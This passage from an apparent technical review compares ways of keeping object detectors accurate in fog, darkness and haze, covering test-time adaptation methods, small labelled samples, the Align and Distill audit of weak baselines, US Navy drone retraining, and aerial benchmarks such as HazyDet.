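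Zhou's method, BCA+, does no training during use. It stores confident detections in groups and records each group's average features, box size and class probabilities. For each new box, it makes a second prediction from the most similar groups and averages this with the detector's own, weighting each by e^(−entropy). Suppose the detector's probabilities for a box are 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "truck", while those from the stored groups are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are 0.50 and 0.72, so the final probability of "car" is about 0.74.

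In artificial fog on Cityscapes, BCA+ raised a large Grounding DINO's mAP50 from 31.3 to 36.2. Half of that gain came from trains, whose AP50 rose from 0.9 to 20.3. AP50 for motorcycles fell from 35.2 to 33.9. With a smaller version of the detector, AP50 for trains stayed below 1, perhaps because the detector found too few trains for BCA+ to store useful examples.

### Simulated corruption and real weather

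Three of the methods were designed for changing or bad weather and have results on both simulated and real conditions. The table gives average AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN detectors.

| Method | Test | Conditions | No adaptation | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMROD | Cityscapes-C | Simulated | 16.4 | 29.2 |
| AMROD | SHIFT | Simulated | 42.7 | 43.9 |
| AMROD | ACDC | Real | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| Wang's pruning | Cityscapes-C | Simulated | 4.5 | 11.4 |
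| Wang's pruning | UAVDT-C (drone footage) | Real fog and night, simulated blur | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Wang's pruning | ACDC | Real | 22.0 | 24.2 |
| CD-Buffer | KITTI, fog at 50 metres | Simulated | 21.3 | 44.8 |
| CD-Buffer | ACDC | Real | 10.0 | 15.6 |

All three methods gained much less on ACDC than on their harshest simulated test. One reason is that heavy artificial corruption leaves more accuracy to recover, since the same detector does well on the clean version of the same images. On ACDC, the detectors also have to cope with different streets and a different camera. The gain on SHIFT was only 1.2 points, even though SHIFT comes from a driving simulator. Cao's team groups it with the real-world tests.

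The three detectors in the ACDC rows start from very different scores, even though all are Faster R-CNNs trained on Cityscapes. CD-Buffer's adapted score is lower than the unadapted score in either other study, so the table can't show which method is best.

Repeated testing on the same images also inflates some of the gains. For the ACDC results, Cao's and Wang's teams ran the detector on the same 400 images per condition ten times and averaged the scores. By the second round, the detector had already adapted to every test image. In the first round, which is closer to a real mission, AMROD gained about 1.7 points and Wang's method about one. CD-Buffer's score of 44.8 in artificial fog may be inflated for a similar reason, because in another test it scored only 34.9 in its first round on the same fog.

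## Training broadly and labelling a few images instead

Test-time adaptation requires no new labels, but the detector then runs on weights that nobody has tested. The fourth approach uses ordinary supervised training instead. Developers start from a strong pretrained model and train it on varied and deliberately altered images, so that fewer conditions are new to it. If the detector still performs poorly in some condition, they label a small sample of images from that condition, retrain, test the result and release a new frozen model.

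Human labels can correct the mistakes that self-training strengthens. Engineers can also compare the old and new models before any vehicle runs the update. Every approach needs some labelled images for testing, so labelling a few hundred more for training extends work already under way.

### Training for weather that nobody has photographed

Single-domain generalisation means training a detector only on images from one set of conditions so that it works in others. The usual benchmark, Diverse Weather, has clear daytime road scenes for training and four other sets for testing: clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and daytime fog. It covers seven classes, including cars, buses and cyclists.

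Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Distribution Dynamics*, present a method called LTFE, which alters the detector's internal features instead of its training pictures. Training goes as follows:

1. The first stage of the detector turns a clear-day picture into a feature map.
2. The software blurs this map and adds noise, eight times in a row. The blur widens by 20% at each step while the added noise weakens, to imitate weather that changes gradually.
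3. A network with a memory reads the eight maps in order. A second network uses the result to compute a small filter, which adjusts the original map.
4. The detector learns to find the labelled objects in the adjusted features. An extra loss keeps each object's features close to the originals and distinct from those of other classes.

In use, LTFE blurs the features of each new image twice and computes a filter for that image, but its trained weights don't change. The table compares the mAP50 scores of LTFE and three test-time methods, all using ResNet-101, a standard image network.

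| Method | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Day fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.4 | 27.5 | 13.7 | 32.6 |
| MemCLR (test-time) | 33.5 | 32.7 | 16.4 | 36.7 |
| SKIP (test-time) | 32.6 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 32.9 |
| ECPG (test-time) | 35.3 | 35.7 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| LTFE without the filter in use | 42.4 | 37.9 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| LTFE | 43.1 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 41.2 |

Almost all of LTFE's gain at night came from training, since switching off the filter during use reduced the gain by only 0.7 points. The test-time methods did not improve detection on clear nights. The comparison does not include a test-time method running on the LTFE-trained detector, though the two might work well together.

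Without the two extra networks and the extra loss, simple blur and noise raised the clear-night score only from 35.4 to 36.8. Rain at night remains very hard. LTFE raised AP50 there from 11.6 to 20.6 on people and from 0.6 to 11.6 on motorcycles, which still leaves the detector unreliable for both. Using a newer pretrained network inside LTFE raised the overall score to 33.4 in night rain and 53.1 on clear nights.

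Scores on this benchmark have since risen quickly. *GIFT* (2026) reports 58.3 in fog and 65.9 in rain at dusk with a transformer-based detector, and also finds night rain hardest. *VFM4SDG* (2026), which uses large pretrained vision models to guide training, made its largest gains in night rain, about 11 points with each of two detectors. Progress looks slower when the detector stays the same. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) scored 28.1 in night rain with a Faster R-CNN, up from 24.5 for an earlier method on the same network.

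### What labels for 5% of the images add

When broad training is not enough, developers can label some images from the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon Robotics measured how much these labels add to the four source-free methods discussed earlier, which had mixed results on BDD100K. They gave each method the human labels for a random 5% of the target images. In Foggy Cityscapes, that is about 149 of the 2,975 training images.

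The team left each method's self-training as it was and added one term to the loss:

L = L_self-training + L_labelled

The second term is the ordinary detection loss on the labelled images. The table shows mAP50 for DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv2 vision network. Before adaptation, it scored 32.6 in fog and 26.2 on BDD100K's daytime images. The oracle, trained with labels for all the target images, scored 62.5 and 58.0.

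| Method | Fog, no labels | Fog, 5% labelled | BDD100K, no labels | BDD100K, 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 46.5 | 52.9 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| LPU | 48.7 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 39.4 |
| LPLD | 47.0 | 55.3 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| DDT | 53.7 | 58.7 | 34.8 | 48.4 |

Labels improved every method, by 4.7 to 8.3 points in fog and by 4.4 to 18.3 points on BDD100K. The BDD100K result matters more because the streets and cameras change, whereas the fog is artificial. On BDD100K, all four methods with labels, even LPU, beat the best result without labels. In fog, the choice of method mattered about as much as the labels, and DDT without labels scored higher than PETS with them.

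Five per cent of BDD100K is probably many more images than Zhang's team had labelled in fog. If the team used the same daytime training set as Li's night translation study, it had about 1,800 labelled images, 12 times as many as in fog. This difference may explain some of the larger gains.

The labels were especially useful for large vehicles, which a detector can miss after self-training. With DDT in fog, AP50 rose from 32.5 to 40.6 on trucks, from 41.7 to 49.4 on trains and from 57.0 to 63.7 on buses, but by only about one point on riders and bicycles. A second detector, DETA, also improved with all four methods in fog, by 2.5 to 10.4 points.

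The team then varied the number of labels, using DDT in fog:

| Share labelled | Images (approximate) | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.7 |
| 1% | 30 | 55.4 |
| 5% | 149 | 58.7 |
| 10% | 298 | 59.9 |

Labelling 149 images closed more than half of the remaining gap to the oracle, and doubling that number added only 1.2 points. Labelling 30 images gained 1.7 points, but this gain is doubtful because the scores from repeated runs with different samples had a standard deviation of 1.8.

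Every detector in the study also trained on unlabelled images, so these results do not show that a team can do without them. Training on labelled images alone can still work well. In the BDD100K test by Kassem Sbeyti's team, the teacher, trained only on labelled images, beat its student in most classes.

The Amazon team also did not test night images, where labels may help less. Labelled night images gave only a small gain in the Bosch study, though they clearly reduced the share of missed pedestrians in George's study.

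### Cleverer uses of the same labels

The labels could also help the detector use the unlabelled images, for example by showing which pseudo-labels to trust. Zhang's team tried ten such additions to the simple method. Some set the thresholds for pseudo-labels or recovered rejected boxes, with the uneven results described earlier. Three others controlled how the detector learned from the pseudo-labels without changing them.

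One of these three looks for conflicts between human labels and pseudo-labels. Each kind of label produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which training would change the weights. Let g_s be the gradient from the human labels and g_p the one from the pseudo-labels. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that g_p · g_s is negative, the software removes the conflicting part:

g_p′ = g_p − (g_p · g_s ÷ |g_s|²) × g_s

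With only two weights, g_s might be (1, 0) and g_p (−0.5, 1). The pseudo-labels would then push the first weight in the opposite direction to the human labels. The formula changes g_p to (0, 1), so the pseudo-labels affect only the second weight.

In fog, this raised the score by 2.1 points with PETS, 1.8 with LPU and 0.5 with DDT, but lowered it by 0.9 with LPLD. None of the ten additions gave a consistent gain, and the best one was different for each of the four methods. With DDT, the ten additions raised the score by an average of 0.1 points when 1% of the images had labels, but lowered it by 0.9 at 5% and 0.8 at 10%. A few were useful when labels were very scarce. One, which used the labels to decide which of the teacher's weights should follow the student faster, added 1.9 points at 1% but nothing at 5% or 10%.

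Deliberately choosing which images to label may be a better use of effort than picking them at random. The team picked at random to keep the experiment simple, and does not claim that this is the most efficient method. Random selection can miss rare objects. If one image in 100 shows a particular armoured vehicle, a random sample of 149 has a 22% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30 has a 74% chance. Searching the recordings for that vehicle first would avoid this.

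### The US Navy's faster updates

Supervised retraining is useful in the field only if the updated model arrives soon enough. Through Project AMMO, the US Navy has tried to speed up such updates for underwater drones that search for mines. The Navy's partner is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military.

*Arize Ai — AMMO*, the Defense Innovation Unit's description of one supplier's part in the project, describes software that monitors models in the field, gets data off the vehicle, retrains the model and prepares it for the vehicle's hardware. The military can then validate the new model and send it back.

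The Navy used these tools in an exercise in autumn 2023. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the tools cut the time for an update by 97%, from six months to a few days. Verdict notes that these figures come from the DIU itself. In Edwards's *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, a Navy commander says that teams collected sensor data during the exercise, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators.

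Much of the old delay had little to do with machine learning. DIU director Doug Beck described the earlier process for one of the drones, the Lionfish, in Taylor (2024), *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*. Operators took the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who returned it six months later. Beck credited AI with cutting this to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australia, but no longer mailing the software must have helped too.

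The programme is only indirect evidence about cameras in fog or darkness. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the models the Navy tested used sonar, which does not depend on light. They do face a similar problem, because a sandy seabed looks different from a rocky one, and the Red Sea looks different from the waters off Hawaii.

DIU officials told Bloomberg that the AI tools had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. The published figures don't measure whether the retrained models found more mines or raised fewer false alarms.

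The Navy has nevertheless expanded the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the project was growing beyond mines. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. The software now combines sonar with visual imaging. Stone also reported a Domino executive's estimate that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.

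Lockheed Martin claims an even shorter cycle for SensorMAX, a system that helps helicopter crews identify submarines by sound. Ground operators retrained its models on new sounds "in minutes" during a July 2026 exercise near Hawaii and sent the results to the helicopters over an encrypted link, according to a company statement quoted in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). SensorMAX also uses sonar, and the statement does not mention accuracy.

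### People, data links and time

People have to label the images by hand. If an image contains 20 objects and each box takes 20 seconds, 149 images take about 17 hours and 1,800 take 200 hours. Several people could finish the smaller set in a day, but they must recognise what they are labelling. Almost anyone can draw a box around a car, but telling two similar armoured vehicles apart in the dark may take a specialist. Somebody also has to test and approve the new model.

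The images have to reach those people, and the new model has to be sent back. On the two-megabit link from the earlier example, 149 images of two megabytes each would take about 20 minutes to send, and the updated detector about 11. A slow link is manageable, but jamming stops the process. Underwater drones in Project AMMO receive updates only when they surface. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), which requests detectors for military use at sea, lists obtaining training data and sending models over the air as unsolved difficulties.

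Conditions may also change before the update arrives. Fog can clear in a few hours, so a model retrained in six days will usually arrive after the fog that prompted it has gone. The retraining is still useful, because fog returns and night comes every day. An enemy's changes are less likely to repeat. If an opponent repaints its vehicles every 60 days, an update that takes six months is always out of date when it arrives, while one that takes six days leaves the detector out of date for a tenth of the time. If the opponent moves to a new decoy every few days, even six days is too slow.

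CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, guidance from a Washington research institute, warns that AI systems perform poorly without frequently updated training data that closely resembles the conditions of use. Broad training reduces how often a team needs such updates, but it can't help a detector recognise a vehicle that was not in its training data. Test-time adaptation can't do this reliably either, because it has no labels for the new vehicle. Test-time adaptation has the greatest advantage over retraining when the objects are familiar, the weather changes during a mission and there is no link to base.

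## How much adaptation gains over a fair baseline

Researchers usually measure the gain from adaptation as the difference in performance between an adapted detector and a source-only model. This difference isolates the effect of adaptation only if the two detectors are otherwise the same. The adapted one often also uses stronger augmentation, weight averaging or a newer backbone, the main network that turns an image into features. Each of these can improve detection in fog or darkness without any foggy or dark training images.

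Strong augmentation includes colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness and contrast, so a detector trains on some faint objects even if every training picture shows a clear day. Gao and colleagues say this is why SoftTeacher, another method, does well on corrupted images. Self-training produces its teacher by keeping a running average of the weights, but developers can also do this during ordinary training, and the averaged weights often cope better with new conditions than the latest ones. A newer backbone, or one pretrained on more pictures, starts with better features. If a paper uses these aids only for its own method, readers will credit adaptation with gains that came from the aids.

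### The Align and Distill audit

Kay and colleagues measured this effect in *Align and Distill*, an audit first posted in 2024. They required the source-only model and the oracle to use every technique that can run without target images. On Foggy Cityscapes, strong augmentation and weight averaging raised the source-only model by 7.2 points of AP50, from 51.9 to 59.1, although it had never trained on fog. The oracle gained only 2.6 points, reaching 67.2. The audit also lists 51.9 for a source-only model with less pretraining, so pretraining may account for part of the 7.2-point gain.

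A gain is easier to judge as a share of the gap between the source-only model and the oracle:

share closed = (adapted − source-only) ÷ (oracle − source-only)

Self-training with a running-average teacher scored 63.5. That was 11.6 points above the source-only model without the training aids, and it closed 91% of the gap between that model and an oracle that also lacked them. When the source-only model and oracle were given the aids for a fair comparison, the gain fell to 4.4 points and the share of the gap closed fell to 54%.

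Earlier papers used much weaker baselines. The table shows how the apparent benefit of Adaptive Teacher, which combines self-training with alignment, changes with the baseline. ImageNet is a large set of photographs for training classifiers. The last column adds pretraining on COCO's labelled boxes.

| AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes | Published | Audit, ImageNet | Audit, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 23.5 | 51.9 | 59.1 |
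| Adaptive Teacher | 50.9 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Oracle | 42.7 | 62.4 | 67.2 |
| Gain from adaptation | 27.4 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Share of gap closed | 143% | 87% | 52% |

In the published figures, Adaptive Teacher more than doubled the source-only score and scored higher than the oracle, a detector trained with human labels. With the audit's settings, Adaptive Teacher's score is higher than published, but its gain over the source-only detector shrinks to 4.2 points and it scores below the oracle.

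Rankings of methods were no more reliable. Adaptive Teacher's published score was 3.3 points above MIC's, but the two teams had used different test labels. With the same labels, the published MIC detector scored higher. When Kay's team rebuilt both methods in the same software, Adaptive Teacher scored clearly higher with the original backbone, but the difference was small with a modern one.

### What alignment and self-training each add

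The audit also tested the two main parts of adaptation, feature alignment and self-training, separately. Alignment alone raised the score from the fair baseline of 59.1 to 61.7, and self-training alone raised it to 63.7. Using both gave 63.9, only 0.2 more than self-training alone, which is about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Kay and colleagues also found that alignment made training less stable, and they left it out of their own method.

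Much of the benefit of self-training depends on how heavily the student's training images are altered. With only flips and changes of scale, the detector scored 52.6, well below a fair source-only model. Adding colour jitter raised the score to 59.0, and also blanking out patches raised it to 63.1.

Removing the labelled source pictures from self-training lowered the score from 64.5 to 59.3, almost exactly the score of the fair source-only model. The audit didn't include source-free methods, which are designed to work without those pictures and may do better. But when a source-free method beats a weak baseline in fog, ordinary training might have produced most of the same gain.

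### Six methods against the same baseline

Kay's team rebuilt five published methods and compared them with their own, ALDI++. UMT combines self-training with image translation, SADA uses alignment alone, and PT (Probabilistic Teacher) uses self-training with soft labels. MIC and Adaptive Teacher both combine self-training with alignment. ALDI++ uses self-training, and its student learns directly from the teacher's scores, without a confidence threshold.

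The simulated-to-real task adapts a car detector from video-game images to Cityscapes. The sonar task adapts a fish detector from one river site in Alaska to another. The first three columns of scores use a ResNet-50 backbone with COCO pretraining, and the last uses a larger vision transformer (ViT).

| AP50 | Fog | Simulated to real | Fish in sonar | Fog, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
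| UMT | 61.4 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| SADA | 54.2 | 71.8 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| PT | 59.2 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| MIC | 61.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 63.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 66.6 |
| ALDI++ | 66.8 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 71.0 |
| Oracle | 67.2 | 86.1 | 73.8 | 74.5 |

On the simulated-to-real task, ALDI++ was the only method to beat the source-only model, by just 1.4 points. This result depends partly on pretraining. With ImageNet pretraining alone, the source-only model scored 61.4, while PT and MIC both scored 64.3.

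A method can score below the fair baseline even if its adaptation helped. SADA scored 54.2 in fog, 2.3 points more than a source-only model without the training aids. Its alignment probably helped, but less than weight averaging, which SADA lacks. A developer could use both, as in the audit's own test of alignment.

The researchers who ran the comparison also had an interest in the outcome, since their own method won. They ran every method with one set of settings across all three tasks, and acknowledge that a better-tuned image translator might have helped UMT. However, their main finding is about the source-only model and doesn't depend on which method came first.

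Stronger models had less to gain from adapting to fog. The gap between the source-only model and the oracle, which was trained on labelled foggy images, was 10.5 points with ImageNet pretraining, 8.1 with COCO pretraining and 6.4 with the vision transformer. ALDI++ gained 12.0, 7.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The unadapted vision transformer scored 68.1, higher than the ResNet-50 oracle, so changing the backbone helped more than labelling every foggy training image.

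The sonar results are less encouraging. The gap on the new river was 7.1 points with ResNet-50 and 7.7 with the stronger vision transformer, but the gain from ALDI++ fell from 9.4 points to 2.1.

ALDI++ and MIC both beat the ResNet-50 oracle on sonar, so an oracle is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit. An oracle trained only on target images can lose to a detector that also trains on labelled source images.

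### Choosing a model without target labels

Even these smaller gains may be too optimistic. Researchers normally measure AP50 on labelled target pictures to choose among a detector's saved versions, called checkpoints, and to choose settings such as the confidence threshold. A user without target labels cannot do this. Kay and colleagues call validation "the elephant in the room" and say that their own results and all earlier ones are only an upper bound. They cite earlier work suggesting that adaptation may bring no improvement under realistic validation. Source-free image classifiers have the same problem. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the methods it compares all report their best accuracy according to target labels.

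In *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained four adaptation methods on three tasks and compared the last checkpoint with the one that scored best on target labels. For Adaptive Teacher in artificial fog, the last checkpoint scored 48.2 and the best 49.3. On the simulated-to-real task, the last scored 28.4 and the best 47.4. Without target labels, a user who kept the last checkpoint would not have known it was 19 points below the best.

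The same team proposed a way to choose without target labels, which combines two measurements:

- *Stability.* The software slightly changes the detector's weights and checks how much its boxes and classes on target pictures move. A checkpoint whose predictions stay steady scores higher.
- *Separation.* The software averages the detector's features for each class in each domain. A checkpoint scores higher if cars in fog resemble cars in clear weather and differ from the other classes.

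Across the 12 combinations of method and task, the last checkpoint averaged 39.3, the one the team chose using its label-free score 42.5, and the best 43.4. Using the score therefore recovered about four fifths of the gap between the last and best checkpoints. It can still lead to a poor choice. In one run, the chosen checkpoint scored 48.8, while the best reached 55.5. The score also only ranks checkpoints against each other, so it can't show whether even the best one beats the unadapted detector.

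If a team uses labelled target pictures to choose its settings, the fair baseline is a detector trained on those same labels. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) objects that a team with such labels may as well train on them. In the Amazon study, labels for only about 149 training pictures added 4.7 to 8.3 points, and Foggy Cityscapes has 500 labelled validation scenes.

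### FogTTA and a modern detector in fog

*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains both a useful comparison and a misleading one. It trained RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector that builds on DINOv2, on clear Cityscapes images. The detector then adapted to the foggy training images in a single pass, one image at a time, through the usual teacher-student loop. The loop discarded pseudo-labels with a confidence below 0.3 and gave more weight to those that seemed more reliable.

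On the foggy validation pictures, RF-DETR scored 56.1 without adaptation and 57.6 with it, while the oracle scored 60.8. Adaptation gained 1.5 of a possible 4.7 points, or 32% of the gap. This share varied widely between classes: it was 79% for riders (3.1 of 3.9 points), 16% for buses and 14% for cars.

The paper also compares FogTTA with seven older methods, which scored between 28.7 and 45.5, and presents the result as better than the state of the art. But RF-DETR without any adaptation already beat the best of them by 10.6 points, so adaptation accounts for 1.5 points of FogTTA's 12.1-point lead. Showing that FogTTA adapts better would require running the older methods on RF-DETR, or FogTTA on their detectors.

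Even the 1.5-point gain is uncertain. Abedi and colleagues compared thresholds by mAP in fog, which requires labels. Changing only the threshold for removing overlapping boxes moved the score between 57.0 and 57.6, so the worst setting they tried would have cut the gain to 0.9 points. They report no spread over repeated runs and don't say which augmentations the unadapted detector was trained with. They also tested the detector after it had processed at least 2,975 foggy pictures, or about 50 minutes of driving in fog at one picture per second. The gain would be smaller early in such a drive.

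### What remains on real images at night

Artificial fog may be too easy a test of adaptation. No method can gain much when the source-only model already does well, whereas the detectors in Mahin's study lost about half their score or more in real darkness. Lavoie and colleagues attribute their modest improvement in artificial fog to the small difference between the two sets of pictures. The audit's evidence is mixed. With ResNet-50 and COCO pretraining, ALDI++ gained more on real sonar data than in artificial fog (9.4 points against 7.7), but with ImageNet pretraining it gained less (5.3 against 12.0). The audit has no pictures of real bad weather or night.

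The nearest equivalent at night is the ACDC test by Lavoie's team, who used weight averaging for every detector, including the baselines. DINO Teacher gained 16.7 points over the source-only detector, closing 95% of the gap to the detector trained with human labels. That is more points than any method in the audit gained over a fair baseline in artificial fog, though the night test was small.

The large labeller behind DINO Teacher was trained on labelled Cityscapes images and never adapted to ACDC, yet it scored 39.4 at night, higher than both the adapted detector and the one trained on human labels. It also did better than the adapted detector in rain, by 47.3 to 39.0, but worse in fog and snow. At night, then, DINO Teacher mostly taught a small detector what a larger one could already do. That is useful if the vehicle can't run the larger model, but otherwise the adapted detector should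 be compared with the larger model without adaptation.

DINO Teacher's gain on BDD100K's daytime pictures also shrank with better backbones, from 18.7 points with VGG16, an old backbone that many papers still use, to 14.6 with ResNet-50 and 10.0 with a small vision transformer. Ordinary self-training gained 1.0, 4.8 and 3.2 points with the same three backbones.

Lavoie's larger night test, on BDD100K, has no source-only score. Adaptive Teacher scored 34.9 on it and DINO Teacher scored 44.1. The clear-night pictures in the Diverse Weather benchmark come from the same collection, and on those, ordinary training with a ResNet-101 backbone scored 35.4 and LTFE scored 43.1. The comparison is rough because Lavoie's detectors used VGG16. It is unclear whether Adaptive Teacher gained anything at night, and the scores suggest that broad training with a newer backbone can come close to DINO Teacher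 without any night pictures.

Li and colleagues' night translation test compared their method with a detector trained only on daytime images. When their method had no night labels, it beat that detector by only 0.36 points.

*Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) improves on DINO Teacher by adding a small module that supplies fine texture to the labeller, so that it misses fewer objects. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues reran DINO Teacher on their own equipment and beat it on ACDC by 1.9 points at night, 4.0 in fog, 6.3 in snow and 9.5 in rain. This is fairer than copying published scores, but it compares two adaptation methods, so it does not measure the gain over no adaptation.

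The results in artificial fog show how slowly practice has changed. The new method scored 57.6 with VGG16, against 53.2 for a rerun of DINO Teacher. Using DINO Teacher's published score of 55.4 would halve the lead from 4.4 points to 2.2. The comparison has no source-only model, and the audit's unadapted ResNet-50 detector had already scored 59.1.

### How to read a claimed gain

- Check that the source-only model has the same backbone, pretraining, augmentation and weight averaging as the adapted detector.
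- Work out the share of the gap closed, using an oracle with the same training aids.
- Find out whether the researchers used target labels to choose the settings or the checkpoint. If they did, compare the result with a detector that trained on those labels.
- Ask how the best unadapted detector that fits the vehicle's hardware would score on the same pictures.
- Look for real pictures of the condition that matters, enough objects in each important class, and results from several runs.
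- Look for separate measurements of missed objects, wrong classes and badly placed boxes. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that two methods can raise the mean equally for different reasons and carry very different risks in use.

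## Whether the gains carry over to aerial imagery

Almost all the gains described so far come from cameras on cars. A drone usually sees its targets from above and from farther away, so they appear smaller and there is more fog in front of them. Aerial detection can also mean two separate tasks, finding vehicles on the ground from a drone or finding a drone against the sky, which is what an airport or an air-defence unit needs. Results on one task may not hold for the other, since vehicles have roads and buildings around them while a drone often has only sky.

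### Smaller targets behind more fog

In *HazyDet*, a benchmark by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), about 63% of the training objects each cover less than 0.1% of the image. Most objects have an area of 64 to 1,024 pixels, roughly 8 × 8 to 32 × 32. With boxes this small, a slight position error can make a detection count as wrong under AP50. For example, a box eight pixels wide fails if it sits three pixels too far to one side.

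The amount of fog in front of a target depends on the slant distance, the straight line from the camera to the target:

d = h ÷ sin θ

Here h is the drone's height and θ is the angle of the target below the horizontal. From a height of 100 metres, a car directly below is 100 metres away, one at 30 degrees is 200 metres away, and one at 14.5 degrees is 400 metres away. The haze therefore varies within one picture and changes whenever the drone climbs or turns towards something nearer the horizon.

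In the fog formula, contrast is multiplied by t = e^(−βd), so doubling the distance squares t. The table shows the effect in fog with a visibility of 500 metres, assuming a car that differs from the road by 70 brightness levels in clear air and is 48 pixels long at 100 metres.

| Distance | Share of contrast left (t) | Contrast | Length in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.55 | 38 | 48 |
| 200 m | 0.30 | 21 | 24 |
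| 400 m | 0.09 | 6 | 12 |
| 800 m | 0.008 | 0.6 | 6 |

Doubling the distance from 100 to 200 metres leaves the car with 55% of its contrast, while doubling it from 400 to 800 metres leaves only 9%. At 800 metres, the car differs from the road by less than one brightness level, which an ordinary 8-bit picture can't record. Doubling the distance is therefore far worse for a target that is already distant and small. Each doubling also cuts the target's area in the image to a quarter, which leaves fewer pixels over which a detector can average out sensor noise. The calculation assumes uniform fog, but real fog often lies in a layer that a drone may fly above.

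Labelled images of these conditions are scarce. Feng and colleagues list only one earlier drone-view detection dataset with real haze, A2I2, which has 359 images and relies on artificial smoke.

### Ground vehicles in synthetic and real haze

HazyDet contains 11,000 synthetic pictures and 600 real ones, with about 383,000 labelled cars, trucks and buses. Feng's team made the synthetic pictures by adding haze to clear drone pictures with the usual formula, varying the haze's thickness and brightness at random. They estimated distances with a neural network, which they chose after asking 280 students and experts which results looked most realistic. The team took the real pictures in fog over cities, countryside and coast, and used 400 for training and 200 for testing.

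The benchmark can be used to compare cleaning up hazy images with training the detector on them. The table shows average precision for a Faster R-CNN, but the paper does not state the overlap threshold.

| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic haze | Real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear drone pictures | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Same detector with the best of nine dehazers | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained on synthetic haze, then on 400 real hazy pictures for the real test | 48.7 | 33.4 |

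The best of the nine dehazers raised the score on real haze by 2.7 points, and three lowered it. One of those three, an older method called DCP, had raised the score on synthetic haze by 4.5 points. A team that chose its dehazer by testing on synthetic haze could therefore have picked one that lowers the score on real haze.

A second stage of training on the 400 labelled real pictures helped much more, raising the score of VFNet, a single-stage detector, on real haze from 25.6 to 35.6. Feng's detector, DeCoDet, builds on VFNet by estimating distance and adjusting its filters to suit. It scored 38.7 in the main comparison and 38.0 in a second table, so the new design added about three points, compared with ten from the labels. Training on the real pictures alone did worse than training on synthetic haze first, because the detectors overfitted to so few examples.

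These results favour labelling a few new images, as the Amazon study did for road scenes. But the gain may be smaller in a new place. Feng's team does not say whether the real training and test pictures came from separate flights, and pictures from the same flight can look very similar.

### Adapting a drone's detector without labels

Chen and colleagues, whose class thresholds for hazy drone pictures were described earlier, tested unsupervised domain adaptation on HazyDet. They trained a Deformable DETR detector on labelled clear pictures and unlabelled hazy ones. Besides using a teacher and student, their method hides parts of the detector's feature map for each hazy picture and trains the detector to fill them in. It hides more when training is going well and less when the loss rises.

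The team then ran the adapted detector, without further training, on HazyDet's 600 real pictures and on 1,469 pictures from DroneVehicle, most of them taken at night. The table gives mAP50.

| Test | No adaptation | Four other adaptation methods | Chen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic haze | 34.6 | 64.0 to 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Real haze | Not reported | 35.5 to 37.3 | 37.7 |
| Mostly night | Not reported | 39.1 to 44.1 | 44.8 |

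The gain of 32.3 points in synthetic haze is among the largest in this field. AP50 rose in every class, from 48.8 to 77.9 on cars, from 13.6 to 44.9 on trucks and from 41.4 to 78.1 on buses. A version without the teacher and student scored 59.5, so most of the gain came from the earlier training on both kinds of picture.

The starting point looks weak, though. Feng's clear-trained Faster R-CNN scored 39.5 on the same test pictures, probably on a stricter measure than AP50, since DAB-DETR trained with labels scored 31.3 in Feng's benchmark and 56.0 mAP50 in Chen's. With a stronger source-only model, the improvement might have been much smaller, as the Align and Distill audit found on roads.

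Chen's team also concludes that adaptation beat some detectors trained with labels. But three of the supervised scores in their table, including 48.7 for Faster R-CNN, match Feng's exactly, so the comparison probably mixes two measures. Chen's adapted detector scored 38.1 on the stricter average over overlap thresholds. A Deformable DETR that Feng's team trained with labels on hazy pictures scored 51.5. If both teams used the same measure, adaptation scored about 13 points lower than ordinary training with labels.

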